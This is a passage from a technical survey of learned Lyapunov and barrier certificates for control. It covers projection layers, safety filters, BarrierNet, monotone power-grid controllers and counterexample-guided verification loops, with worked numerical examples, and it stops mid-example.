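*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, April 2026) compares hard projection directly with penalties. The network takes the matrices A and B of a linear system x′ = Ax + Bw, where w is a disturbance of length at most 1. It returns a matrix P for which the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 should be forward invariant. This holds if P satisfies a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on P to have no negative eigenvalues.

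No simple formula gives the nearest P that satisfies a linear matrix inequality (LMI), so the layer alternates between two easier projections. One replaces the inequality's matrix with the nearest matrix that some P can produce, and the other sets the matrix's negative eigenvalues to zero. The table shows the share of outputs that violated the inequality for systems like those in training, systems that settle up to ten times more slowly, and systems with disturbances three times as strong.

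| Method | Like training | Slower systems | Stronger disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 12.0% | 94.4% | 77.7% |
| LMI-Net, 500 steps | 12.9% | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 steps | 4.9% | 1.4% | 12.7% |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both methods used the same training loss and the same network, which had two layers of 64 units. On familiar systems, penalties did slightly better than a projection stopped after 500 steps, but they nearly always failed on unfamiliar systems. With 4,000 steps, the projection matched a standard solver's success rate and was 9 to 35 times faster.

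In a harder task, the network also had to produce a linear controller. On unfamiliar systems, 79.2% of the outputs from the network trained with penalties violated the inequality, and 56.7% of its controllers left the system unstable. With 4,000 projection steps, no controller left the system unstable, but 3.4% of the outputs still violated the inequality. The solver produced no violations and took only about twice as long. All the systems in both tasks had two state variables, so the results do not show how the method scales to larger systems.

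Tang and colleagues prove only that the steps converge to a valid P if they continue forever. An output after finitely many steps is not guaranteed to be valid, so "by construction" does not strictly apply to the layer as it runs. Checking whether a particular output is valid takes little compute, because it only requires the eigenvalues of one small matrix. If the output is not valid, the program can take more steps or call the solver. Projecting onto a slightly stricter inequality would also ensure that finitely many steps suffice, though the number would remain unknown.

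### A stable model and a stable system

A valid output from LMI-Net certifies the system whose matrices the network received. Projecting learned dynamics gives a weaker guarantee, because the projection changes the dynamics to satisfy the decrease condition for V. The certificate therefore applies to the learned model, and the system that produced the data may behave differently.

Bae and colleagues build the condition only indirectly into their observer, a program that estimates a system's full state from partial measurements. They apply the projection to a pair of auxiliary networks, then train the actual observer to match them. The guarantee is exact for the auxiliary pair, but it holds for the observer only up to the matching error and the error of the learned dynamics. In a test on a chaotic system with noise-free measurements, the observer's error after the first second was 0.98, compared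 with 1.65 for an existing method.

The main objection to forced stability is that it produces a valid certificate regardless of the data. Suppose the true system is x′ = x, which moves away from the target, x = 0, at every other state. Any stable model must move towards the target, so its velocity is wrong by more than |x| at each of those states. In this case the poor fit reveals the problem, because the model predicts velocities less accurately than a model that never moves.

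A local fault is easier to miss. The penalty training section described a system that decays towards zero except in a narrow band around 0.55, where a push stops 23% of starting states from reaching the target. With V = ½x² and α = 1, a projected model can match this system everywhere except in the band, where it leaves out the push. Its mean squared error over the interval from −1 to 1 is about 0.017, or 5% of the system's mean squared velocity, which a developer could easily take for noise. The model would still come with a proof that all its trajectories reach the target, including those from starting states where the real system fails to reach it.

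One reply is that the misfit can at least be measured in meaningful units. Bae and colleagues note that the distance between the model and the data is a velocity error, whereas the size of a penalty depends on the arbitrary scale of V. The largest error, which reaches about 1.7 in the band, is more informative than the average, but finding it still requires a sample there. It also helps to train an unconstrained model on the same data and inspect any state where it fits much better than the stable model. Harting and colleagues already train the proposal alone before adding their layer, so their method allows this comparison without extra training.

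Another reply is that engineers often know from physics that a system is stable. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) argues that a model should reflect this knowledge. The constraint supplies information that the samples lack, as it did for the eight-link pendulum. But this defense assumes that the system is stable, so it cannot also be evidence of stability.

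The guarantee transfers to the true system only if the model's error is bounded at every relevant state, including those between samples. Min and colleagues prove that if this error is small enough, the true system at least reaches a neighborhood of the target. The system with the narrow band does not meet that condition, however small the average error is.

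## Building stability and safety into the controller

Unlike projecting a learned model, projecting the controller's action changes what the machine does, so the guarantee applies to the real closed loop if the equations used in the projection are correct.

### Filtering the action

For dynamics x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule gives dV/dt = a + b · u. Here a = ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes without any input, and b = gᵀ∇V measures how strongly each input affects that rate. The condition dV/dt ≤ −αV is therefore a linear inequality in u. The filter is the small quadratic program from the first section, which finds the action nearest to the proposal u₀ that satisfies the inequality. With one inequality and no limits on u, the solution has the same form as the projection of learned dynamics:

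u = u₀ − [max(0, a + αV + b · u₀) / ‖b‖²] b

For a barrier function, h replaces V and γ replaces α.

Suppose there is one input, with a + αV = 1 and b = 2. The condition is then 1 + 2u ≤ 0. The proposal u = 0 violates it, and the nearest action that satisfies it is u = −0.5. The proposal u = −0.8 already satisfies it and would pass unchanged.

Now suppose that the actuator (the motor or valve that applies the input) can deliver only |u| ≤ 0.4. The best available input is −0.4, which gives 1 + 2u = 0.2. No admissible input satisfies the condition, so the guarantee fails at this state. If the controller computes −0.5 and then clips it to −0.4, the computed input satisfies the condition but the applied input does not.

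Whether V still falls depends on how much of the sum a + αV = 1 comes from a. If a = 0.7 and αV = 0.3, the action −0.4 gives dV/dt = −0.1, so V still falls, and a smaller α would make the condition achievable. If a = 0.9, V rises at a rate of 0.1 even at full effort, and no positive α makes the condition achievable.

For one inequality, a program can check directly whether a solution exists. If each input satisfies |uᵢ| ≤ mᵢ, the inputs can lower dV/dt by at most Σ|bᵢ|mᵢ, so one exists exactly when a + αV ≤ Σ|bᵢ|mᵢ. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.8, so there is no solution.

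Inequalities that each have a solution can still conflict. According to *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026), such conflicts, together with actuator limits, can leave the program solvable in only part of the state space. The paper derives exact conditions for cases where several barrier inequalities constrain the input along the same direction. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (November 2026) added a direct feasibility test that covers limits on both an actuator's position and its speed, as when an aircraft's control surfaces are close to those limits. The test distinguishes a lack of control authority from a numerical failure of the solver, which is the only one of the two that can be fixed in software.

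### BarrierNet

A filter added after training can make a controller perform badly, because the network never learned to allow for the corrections. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, make the quadratic program the last layer of the network and train through it. The layer minimizes

½uᵀHu + Fᵀu

subject to the barrier inequalities and the actuator limits. Earlier layers can supply H and F, which determine the preferred action, −H⁻¹F, and the cost of departing from it. To train these layers, the program differentiates the equations that the optimal u satisfies. This gives a linear system, whose solution shows how the loss changes with each parameter.

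The earlier layers also set how cautious each barrier inequality is. Suppose for now that a car is at distance d from a wall and its input is its speed v towards the wall. With h = −d, the barrier condition is v ≤ γd. At 10 meters, γ = 0.1 allows 1 meter per second and γ = 1 allows 10. At the wall, neither lets the car move closer. Safety therefore holds for any positive γ, and the network can set γ based on its observations of the surroundings. Xiao and colleagues introduced this freedom because fixed barrier conditions often keep a robot further from obstacles than necessary.

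A real car controls its acceleration, which does not appear in the rate of change of d. The layer therefore applies the condition twice. It first requires v ≤ p₁d, then requires that p₁d − v not fall too fast. For constant p₁ and p₂ this gives

acceleration ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v

Suppose the car is 5 meters from the wall, moving at 5 m/s, and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². With p₁ = p₂ = 1, the inequality requires braking at 5 m/s², so the program has no solution, although the car could stop in about 3.1 meters. With p₁ = p₂ = 2, the car need not brake yet. If it then brakes only as hard as the inequality requires, its braking never exceeds 3.7 m/s². An infeasible program therefore shows only that the chosen inequality cannot be enforced in that state, not that the state is unsafe. Training can adjust p₁ and p₂ so that the inequality can be enforced there.

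Xiao and colleagues include the actuator limits in the program, but the safety theorem they rely on assumes that the action satisfies the barrier inequality at all times, so it does not guarantee safety when the program has no solution. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) makes feasibility part of the learning problem.

BarrierNet also requires known dynamics in which the input enters linearly. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) removes the linearity requirement by treating the input as an extra state variable and choosing its rate of change. The barrier condition is linear in that rate, so the layer is still a quadratic program.

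### A filter built on a learned Lyapunov function

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, prove that a filter with a single Lyapunov inequality and unlimited inputs has a solution at every state exactly when a + αV ≤ 0 wherever b = 0. The input drops out of the inequality at those states, so V must already be falling fast enough without control. At all other states, a large enough input in the direction opposite b satisfies the inequality.

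For the pendulum in the first section, b is zero on the line θ + 2ω = 0, where V decreases at a rate equal to its own value. The filter therefore always has a solution if α is at most 1. If α is larger, it has no solution on that line except at the target.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini describe a two-joint robot arm with ten numbers and control it with two torques, so the states with b = 0 generally form an eight-dimensional set rather than isolated points. The xᵀP(x)x form of their certificate does not ensure that the theorem's condition holds at these states. For example, the condition fails at any flat point of V away from the target.

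The correction can also be very large at states close to this set, because its length is the violation divided by ‖b‖, and ‖b‖ is small there. If b were 0.01 instead of 2 in the one-input example, the filter would command u = −50 − 50 = −100.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested the filter in simulation. Reinforcement learning supplied a torque correction to a Slotine–Li controller, a standard adaptive design for robot arms, and the filter then adjusted the result. The table gives the tracking error in radians for the two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kg. In the last row, the inequality includes a margin for errors in the learned dynamics.

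| Controller | Normal friction | Five times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| Slotine–Li alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With learned torque, no filter | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With filter, hand-derived V | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With filter, learned V | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| With filter, learned V and margin | 0.443 | 0.452 |

The learned V accounts for most of the improvement, while the margin makes the arm track worse than Slotine–Li alone. The 0.4 kg load is also a favorable case for the method. Across eight loads from 0 to 1.5 kg and both friction levels, the learned controller beat Slotine–Li in only 3 of the 16 combinations. With no load and normal friction, its error was 22.1 radians, more than three full turns, compared with 0.50 radians for Slotine–Li. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this failure to states where ‖b‖ is nearly zero. Switching the filter off near those states reduced the instability but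 did not remove it.

They report that no run with a load of 0.4 kg or more lost track of the target, and call this consistent with the theorem. This result is weak evidence because they checked the theorem's condition only at sampled states and the theorem does not account for torque limits.

On a simulated seven-joint arm, the filter intervened in 36% of steps, and the tracking error was 0.165 radians, compared with 0.162 for a controller that had the exact dynamics. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the filter intervened in about 70% of steps whatever the reward. The paper attributes this to V having adapted to the old policy, which made the filter block departures from it. It recommends training V from scratch whenever the task changes.

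### Why a monotone controller stabilizes a power grid

No filter is needed if every controller the network can represent makes a known Lyapunov function decrease. This is possible for power grids because a Lyapunov function can be derived from their physics. When demand exceeds generation, the grid's frequency drops, and the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries can respond by supplying more power. The usual rule, droop control, makes the response proportional to the frequency deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) replaces this linear rule with a learned curve.

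The simplest case is one generator connected to a large grid. Let δ be its angle relative to the grid and ω its frequency deviation:

δ′ = ω
Mω′ = p − Dω − u(ω) − B sin δ

Here M is the inertia, p the net power supplied, D the damping and B the strength of the line. The controller reduces the supplied power by u(ω). At the resting angle δ*, p = B sin δ*. Take the energy

V = ½Mω² + B(cos δ* − cos δ) − p(δ − δ*)

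Its rate of change is

dV/dt = ω(p − Dω − u(ω) − B sin δ) + (B sin δ − p)ω = −Dω² − ωu(ω)

The terms with p and B cancel, so if u(ω) has the same sign as ω, the controller never makes V rise, whatever the inertia or line strength.

A grid with many buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect, needs a stronger condition. After a change in load, all buses settle at a shared frequency deviation ω*, which need not be zero and depends on the size of the change. The corresponding calculation gives

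dV/dt = −Σ [Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² + (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))]

The second product must not be negative for any ω* that could arise. This holds if each uᵢ is monotone, meaning that it never decreases as ωᵢ increases. Each bus can meet this condition separately, using only its own frequency.

This V momentarily stops decreasing when all frequencies equal ω* but the angles are still away from their equilibrium values, as with the leaning pendulum in the first section. Cui and colleagues add a small term that couples angles and frequencies, which makes the decrease strict.

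The paper's argument supports convergence from a sublevel set of V that fits inside the region where the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. The paper states that the region of attraction includes every state in that region, but a decrease condition on a region does not keep trajectories inside it. For example, two buses with equal angles but very different frequencies soon swing more than 90 degrees apart.

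### The network and the simulations

The controller at each bus is a piecewise linear function through the origin, built from ReLU units that switch on one after another as the deviation grows. Training adjusts the slope of each piece, and the parameterization allows only non-negative slopes. The controller then clips its output to the actuator limits. Clipping a non-decreasing function of one variable leaves it non-decreasing, so the limits do not break the guarantee here, although they did for the filter. Cui and colleagues also prove that such networks can approximate any bounded monotone function that passes through the origin and has limited slope.

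They tested the method on a standard 39-bus, 10-generator model of the New England grid. The loss combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort over two seconds of simulated time. A network without the monotone structure also reached a stable training loss but produced large, growing oscillations in simulation. The monotone controllers brought the grid to rest, and their average loss was 11.4% lower than that of the best linear droop control. The test used a more detailed generator model than the proof does, so the evidence for these results comes only from simulation.

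Primary control of this kind leaves a steady frequency error. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies monotone networks to an integral variable instead, which returns the frequency to its nominal value and the grid to its optimal steady state. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, lists frequency and voltage control as uses of monotone networks and notes that these networks can be hard to train.

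### Voltage control with communication

For voltage, the controllers adjust reactive power, the part of the power flow that mainly affects voltage. Earlier designs required the response at every bus to be monotone in that bus's own voltage. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, require this only of the controllers as a group. If φ(v) lists the responses to the voltages v, the condition is

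(φ(v) − φ(v′)) · (v − v′) ≤ 0

for any two sets of voltages v and v′. One bus may then respond the "wrong" way if others compensate. The controllers satisfy this condition by construction because φ is minus the gradient of a sum of input-convex networks, one for each group of buses that can communicate.

The Lyapunov function is (v − v*)ᵀX⁻¹(v − v*), where v* is the resting voltage and the matrix X describes how reactive power changes the voltages. Each update moves the reactive power a fraction ε of the way to φ(v). When Yuan and colleagues expand the change in the Lyapunov function, the only term whose sign is uncertain is a positive multiple of (φ(v) − φ(v*)) · (v − v*), which the condition makes zero or negative. A small enough ε then guarantees that the function decreases. The proof uses linearized power flow, so it establishes only local stability for the true equations, with an unknown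 region of attraction.

Actuator limits can again leave the controller outside its stability proof. Yuan and colleagues clip each bus's output and acknowledge that their analysis does not cover this step. When controllers communicate, clipping can break the group condition. Suppose two controllers respond with −(v₁ + 0.9v₂) and −(0.9v₁ + v₂), which together satisfy it. If the second is stuck at its limit while v₁ rises by 1 and v₂ falls by 2, the first response rises by 0.8 and the product above is +0.8, which violates the condition. The stability proof then no longer applies, though the system may still be stable.

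Yuan and colleagues trained the controllers to imitate optimal power flow, a centralized calculation that uses data from the whole network, and simulated them on a 49-bus model of a university microgrid with 13 controllable solar generators. Over one test day, the cost fell by 67.5% without communication and by 70.6% with full communication, compared with 80.8% for optimal power flow. Even with full communication, the remaining cost was 53% higher than under optimal power flow. They attribute the gap partly to missing information from the other buses and partly to the monotonicity requirement, which is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

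### Replacing monotonicity with a matrix inequality

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different constraint in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*. Their controller is a function of four measurements rather than one variable. They bound each activation function between two straight lines through the origin and require the network's weights to satisfy a linear matrix inequality that makes the Lyapunov function xᵀPx decrease. The network is trained to imitate an offline optimizer that is given the size of each disturbance in advance.

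In a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with diesel generators and wind turbines, a 0.75 MW imbalance lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. The stability proof covers a reduced linear model and does not guarantee that the frequency stays above the 59.5 Hz limit. That depends on how well the network imitates the optimizer, and even on the linear model, some trajectories dipped slightly below the limit. Training enforces the link between the weights and the inequality only to within a stopping tolerance, so the final weights need to be checked separately.

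### What the two routes cost

A filter needs numerical values for a and b at each step, and if they are wrong, the filtered action can violate the true condition. In the one-input example, if the true condition is 1.3 + 2u ≤ 0, the filtered action −0.5 violates it by 0.3. The filter also needs the state, and Bae and colleagues point out that most certificate-based controllers assume the true state is available. The monotone frequency controller doesn't need the values of the inertia and line strengths or the state of the other buses, but it does need equations of the right form, with positive damping, no resistance in the lines and an immediate response to frequency. Resistance would leave terms in dV/dt that no longer cancel.

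The methods also differ in how much they compute online. BarrierNet solves a quadratic program at every step, and even the closed-form filter must evaluate the gradient of V and a model of the dynamics, while a monotone controller only evaluates one small function of a local measurement.

In return, the filter leaves an acceptable proposal unchanged, whereas monotonicity restricts the response at every state, including those where a different response would be stable. That restriction still left room to improve on linear droop. The greater limitation is that the monotonicity approach needs a suitable Lyapunov function that is already known. It has worked for grids because they have one, but it does not transfer directly to, say, a walking robot. For such a robot, V usually has to be learned, and before a filter can rely on it, someone has to search for states where no admissible input decreases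 V.

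## Searching for counterexamples and retraining

Most training loops combine two kinds of search for violations. A falsifier looks for a state where the candidate breaks a condition, but proves nothing when it finds none. A verifier either proves the condition over a whole region or reports that it could not, often with a counterexample. The usual loop is:

1. Train a candidate V, and often a controller, on sampled states.
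2. Search the region for states where the candidate breaks a condition.
3. Add those states to the training data.
4. Retrain and search again.
5. Stop when a verifier proves that no violation remains.

Computer scientists developed this procedure, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), to generate programs. Chang and colleagues use such a loop and call their solver a falsifier, but it can prove that no violation exists, so it is a verifier.

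### A loop that took three rounds

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, ran the loop on the system from the first section that has no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole plane:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂
x₂′ = −x₂

They required V to meet the conditions only on a disc of radius 100. Their network had two units that square their inputs, so V was a quadratic form. The first candidate met the conditions at every random sample, but the verifier found a violation elsewhere in the disc. Retraining produced a second candidate, in which the verifier also found a violation, and then a third, which passed.

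A short calculation shows what the loop had to find. For V = x₁² + bx₂²,

dV/dt = 2x₁²(x₂ − 1) − 2bx₂²

This can be positive only where x₂ > 1, and there b must exceed x₁²(x₂ − 1)/x₂². The largest value of that expression on the disc is about 2,499, near x₂ = 2 with x₁ almost 100, so b = 2,500 works but b = 2,000 is too small. For b = 2,000, the counterexample with the largest violation is near x₂ = 2.5 and rules out every b up to about 2,400. A counterexample with a smaller violation, at (90, 2), rules out only values up to 2,025.

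The proof establishes the decrease condition on the whole disc, but convergence only from a sublevel set that fits inside it. With b = 2,500, the largest such ellipse reaches 100 in x₁ but only 2 in x₂, so it covers 2% of the disc's area. No quadratic V covers noticeably more. A larger disc requires a larger b, and the ellipse grows along x₁ but not along x₂.

### Gradient ascent

The search that needs the least computation starts from random states and moves each one in steps that increase the violation, which in discrete time is V(next state) − V(x). If a step leaves the region, the program moves the state back to the nearest point inside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli run this search every tenth pass through the data.

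The system from the section on penalties, with a narrow band around 0.55, shows how much the ascent helps. With V = x², dV/dt is positive on only 1.1% of the interval from −1 to 1, so ten random samples miss the fault 89% of the time. Ten ascents that move 0.005 per step miss it only about 7% of the time. Outside the band dV/dt is −2x², so the ascents move towards x = 0, and every ascent that starts above about 0.525 ends up in the band. Those that start lower move to the target and never find the fault.

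### Solvers with a tolerance

Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, including formulas with sines and tanh units. They used it to search for a state where Σxᵢ² ≥ ε and either V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. dReal either proves that no such state exists or returns a state that satisfies the formula after its inequalities are loosened by a small tolerance δ.

The second answer can be a false counterexample, meaning a state that comes within δ of breaking a condition but does not break it. In the linear pendulum loop from the first section, V is a valid Lyapunov function with dV/dt = −V, but with δ = 0.01, dReal may still return any state where V ≤ 0.01. These states lie within about 0.14 of the target, so users of dReal leave out a ball around the target. Taken literally, Chang and colleagues' formula for the final check left out a ball of radius 0.2 for the pendulum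 and 0.1 for their other three systems.

False counterexamples cannot make a proof wrong, because the loop uses them only as extra samples, but they can stall the loop. Such a state already meets the conditions, so it adds nothing to a hinge loss. Retraining may then leave the candidate unchanged, and dReal can return the same state again. A smaller δ, a larger ball or a margin in the loss can fix this.

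Abate and colleagues avoid the problem by using only polynomials. If the network uses squaring units and the dynamics are polynomial, V and dV/dt are also polynomials, and the solver Z3 can check the conditions on them exactly. Every counterexample is therefore real, and the proof can include the target's immediate surroundings. However, the dynamics cannot contain sines, and the network cannot use tanh.

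### Mixed-integer programs

A ReLU unit computes w = max(0, y), which has two linear pieces. If y always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, a variable β that must be 0 or 1 can select the piece:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ Uβ, w ≤ y − L(1 − β)

Setting β = 1 forces w = y, and setting β = 0 forces w = 0. A mixed-integer program combines these constraints for every unit and maximizes the violation over the region.

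*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses ReLU-type networks for V, the controller and the dynamics, so this description is exact. The solver returns the worst violation in the region, along with other counterexamples found during the search. If the maximum violation is zero, reached at the target, the condition holds throughout the region. The proof applies to the network that models the dynamics, not to the physical equations. According to Wu and colleagues, the check also allows a small tolerance near the target.

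Wu and colleagues instead work with known equations and enclose them between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. The solver may then return a next state that the bounds allow but the equations do not, so a counterexample can again be false. Evaluating V at the true next state shows whether the counterexample is real.

| Search | If it reports a violation | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A real violation, though perhaps not the worst | Proves nothing |
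| dReal | A violation or a state within δ of one | Proof outside a ball around the target |
| Z3, polynomials only | A real violation | Proof that can include states next to the target |
| Mixed-integer, dynamics as a ReLU network | The worst violation and often others | Proof for the network model |
| Mixed-integer, limits on known dynamics | A state that needs checking | Proof outside a neighborhood of the target |

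### How much one counterexample repairs

At best, retraining ensures that the condition holds at the added state. If, after retraining, dV/dt is −m at that state and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the condition also holds within a distance of m/L. Because all states share the network's weights, retraining may also fix violations much further away, but it can create new ones elsewhere.

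Abate and colleagues found that adding one or two states at a time often produced long runs of counterexamples close together, because the network overfitted to the new states. They therefore add 20 random points near each counterexample. Dai and colleagues add every counterexample the solver returns. They also propose using gradient descent to lower the worst violation directly, which avoids a growing data set but requires solving the mixed-integer program again as the weights change.

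A ReLU network divides the state space into regions on which it is linear, and Yarbrough and colleagues return a counterexample from every region that contains a violation. An early candidate for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, produced 221 counterexamples. The search found the first in about 2 seconds and finished in about 12. Yarbrough and colleagues then move each violation of the decrease condition to the nearby point where the violation is largest before adding it to the data.

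Violations become harder to find as training removes the easy ones. On a two-joint robot arm, the verifier α,β-CROWN took 2.6 seconds to find a violation in an early candidate and 53 minutes in a late one, where only one region still contained a violation.

### Results up to 2023

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, checking never took more than about 7% of the total time. The table of results gives no unit, but the times are presumably in seconds. Training took 25.5 and checking 0.6 for the pendulum, compared with 6,000 and 458 for the two-link robot. Training times for the vehicle and the ducted fan fell in between.

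Abate and colleagues compared their method with Chang and colleagues' on four polynomial systems, considering only states with no negative coordinates. Their method succeeded out to radii of 100 to 1,000. Chang and colleagues' method succeeded at radius 1, with a ball of radius 0.1 left out, and timed out beyond that. The sum-of-squares package SOSTOOLS did better than either on the system above, reaching a radius of 800 in 6.7 seconds, while Abate and colleagues' network reached 500 in 12 seconds. But on two of the other systems, Z3 could not check the SOSTOOLS result in time.

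Abate and colleagues also varied the size of the network. At radius 500, a single layer of 2 units timed out, while a layer of 50 took 12 seconds. A single layer of squaring units computes a quadratic form at any width, and two units can already represent every quadratic form needed here, so the extra units must have made training easier. Abate and colleagues suggest instead that small networks may lack flexibility. Networks with two layers can represent more functions, yet only one of the five succeeded at radius 100, and none did at larger radii.

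This work led to Fossil, a general tool for producing certificates. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) describe a version that also trains controllers and covers the reach, avoid and remain properties introduced earlier. It supports the solvers dReal, Z3 and CVC5. They ran it ten times on each of 17 benchmarks, 16 of which had two or three state variables. All ten runs succeeded on 12 of those 16, and nine succeeded on each of the other four. The remaining benchmark was a safety problem with eight variables, on which seven runs succeeded, taking 124 seconds on average.

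The random starting weights made a large difference. On one region-of-attraction benchmark with three variables, the successful runs took between 1.3 and 312 seconds. Training took at most 0.04 seconds, so nearly all the time went on checking, whereas Chang and colleagues found the opposite.

In another test, Fossil took 50 seconds to produce a controller and a two-part certificate for a pendulum that had to reach a small box around the upright position and stay near it. The model was easier to control than a real pendulum because it had a second input that changed the angle directly. In Yarbrough and colleagues' tests, Fossil did not finish within the one-hour limit on the Lorenz system, the two-joint arm and an epidemic model with eight or more variables.

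In 2023, Wu and colleagues developed a method for discrete-time systems that used gradient ascent for most of the search and ran the mixed-integer verifier only as a last resort, because running it in every round would have made the loop too slow. On the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, the method was several to ten times faster than earlier continuous-time methods and certified regions that were larger by similar factors. It was also the first automated method to produce provably stable controllers for their cart-pole and planar drone benchmarks, though "stable" here has the weaker meaning of reaching a small neighborhood of the target. Removing either the gradient search or the mixed-integer verifier made the results much worse.

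### Why the loop may never end

Neither Abate and colleagues nor Edwards and colleagues can guarantee that their loops end. If no certificate of the chosen form exists, for example because the system is unstable, the loop can keep producing counterexamples with no indication of why. Gradient descent can also fail to satisfy the conditions at the stored samples, or each round of retraining can remove one violation and create another elsewhere.

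Retraining would eventually stop producing new violations under two assumptions, though ordinary training guarantees neither. The first is that every retrained candidate has dV/dt ≤ −m at all stored states, and the second is that dV/dt never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Each new counterexample is then at least m/L away from every earlier one, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. But for a ball of radius 1 and m/L = 0.01, the standard upper bound on their number is about 40,000 in two dimensions and 7 × 10¹³ in six.

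Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, obtain a useful guarantee by restricting V. The controller is a ReLU network, but V is a quadratic form xᵀPx. At a fixed state x, the decrease condition is

f(x)ᵀPf(x) − xᵀPx < 0

which is linear in the entries of P. Each counterexample therefore rules out a half-space of matrices permanently, including the current one.

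Their learner chooses its next P from deep inside the set of remaining matrices, so that any cut removes a substantial part of the set. In the disc example, which has one unknown, if b lies between 0 and 4,000, the first guess is 2,000. The worst counterexample removes everything up to about 2,400, and the next guess, about 3,200, is valid.

If the set of valid matrices has nonzero volume, this cutting-plane method finds one after finitely many rounds. If no matrix remains, no certificate of that form exists on the region. Chen and colleagues extend the method to piecewise quadratic functions and credit Ravanbakhsh with an earlier, similar design for control Lyapunov functions. These guarantees do not carry over to training all the weights of a deep network, because the condition is not linear in the weights. Each counterexample then excludes an irregular set of weights, and gradient descent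 does not track which weights remain.

### Signs of trouble

Counterexamples that keep appearing in new places suggest that the network is fixing one region at the expense of another. A falling number of violating regions is a better sign of progress than a falling loss. Keeping old counterexamples also helps. Ledesma Martin and Pauli keep every state their verifier returns but replace the rest of the training set each round. Even so, their plain network averaged 5.4 rounds on the vehicle, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so one slow run does not show that the loop has failed.

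A V that flattens as training continues is another warning sign. Scaling V down shrinks the penalties and also produces more false counterexamples. In the linear pendulum example, if V is divided by 100 and δ stays at 0.01, dReal can return states up to 1.4 from the target, instead of 0.14.

The certified region can also shrink until the conditions become easy to meet. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, shrink it deliberately. They combine several safety limits hᵢ(x) ≤ 1 into one smooth barrier function,

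h(x) = (1/τ) log Σ exp(τhᵢ(x))

where a larger τ brings h closer to the largest hᵢ. The set to certify is h ≤ 1. If the verifier finds a state on its boundary where no input makes h fall, the program adds a new linear limit that places this state just outside the set. It then rebuilds h and checks again, up to a maximum number of cuts.

Every new limit adds a positive term to the sum, so h rises everywhere and the set shrinks slightly even far from the counterexample. On one system with two state variables, the first barrier failed but a version with several cuts passed, and its safe set was still larger than that of a published sum-of-squares design. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the remaining set is large enough to be useful, so the size of the final set matters as much as whether it passes.

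### What each ending certifies

When the loop ends with a proof, the conditions hold for the verifier's model at every state in the checked region, except in any neighborhood left out. If the user loosened the conditions to help the solver, as Chang and colleagues did for the fan and the robot, the proof covers only the loosened conditions.

If the loop ends because a falsifier found no counterexample, the candidate is still not certified. The falsifier has tested it harder than random sampling would, but in the band example, even ten ascents can all miss a fault that affects 23% of starting states.

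If the loop runs out of time, we still don't know whether the system is stable. If the last search found a real counterexample, that candidate is invalid, but another might work. If the verifier itself ran out of time, the candidate may be valid. Any proofs already completed remain valid, as in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's ring-by-ring expansion.

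## Proving the conditions over a whole region

A verifier usually cuts the region into pieces and computes a bound on the checked quantity that holds throughout each piece.

### A grid and a slope limit

Let q be the quantity that must be negative, such as dV/dt. Suppose q never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, where the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable (the maximum norm). If q is below −0.01 at some state, it is negative everywhere within 0.01/10 = 0.001 of that state. If the region is divided into cells of width 0.002, every state is within 0.001 of the center of its cell. Checking that q is below −0.01 at every center therefore proves the condition over the whole region.

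The box from −1 to 1 has 1,000 such cells along each axis. That makes 10⁶ cells in two dimensions, 10¹² in four and 10¹⁸ in six. At a billion evaluations per second, the check takes a millisecond in two dimensions, 17 minutes in four and 32 years in six.

In the earlier example with a narrow band around 0.55, the slope of dV/dt reaches about 190. At the grid point x = 0.5, dV/dt is −0.5, which proves the condition only within about 0.0026 of that point. Most of the gap before the next grid point remains unproved, so the method does not pass the faulty system.

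Outside the band, though, the slope never exceeds 4, so a grid that applies the worst slope everywhere wastes most of its cells. It is better to compute a separate bound for each piece of the region and split only the pieces where that bound doesn't prove the condition.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound by hand

Take a system with one state variable, x′ = x + u, whose controller is a network with two ReLU units:

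u(x) = −2.25 − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + 2 ReLU(x − 4)

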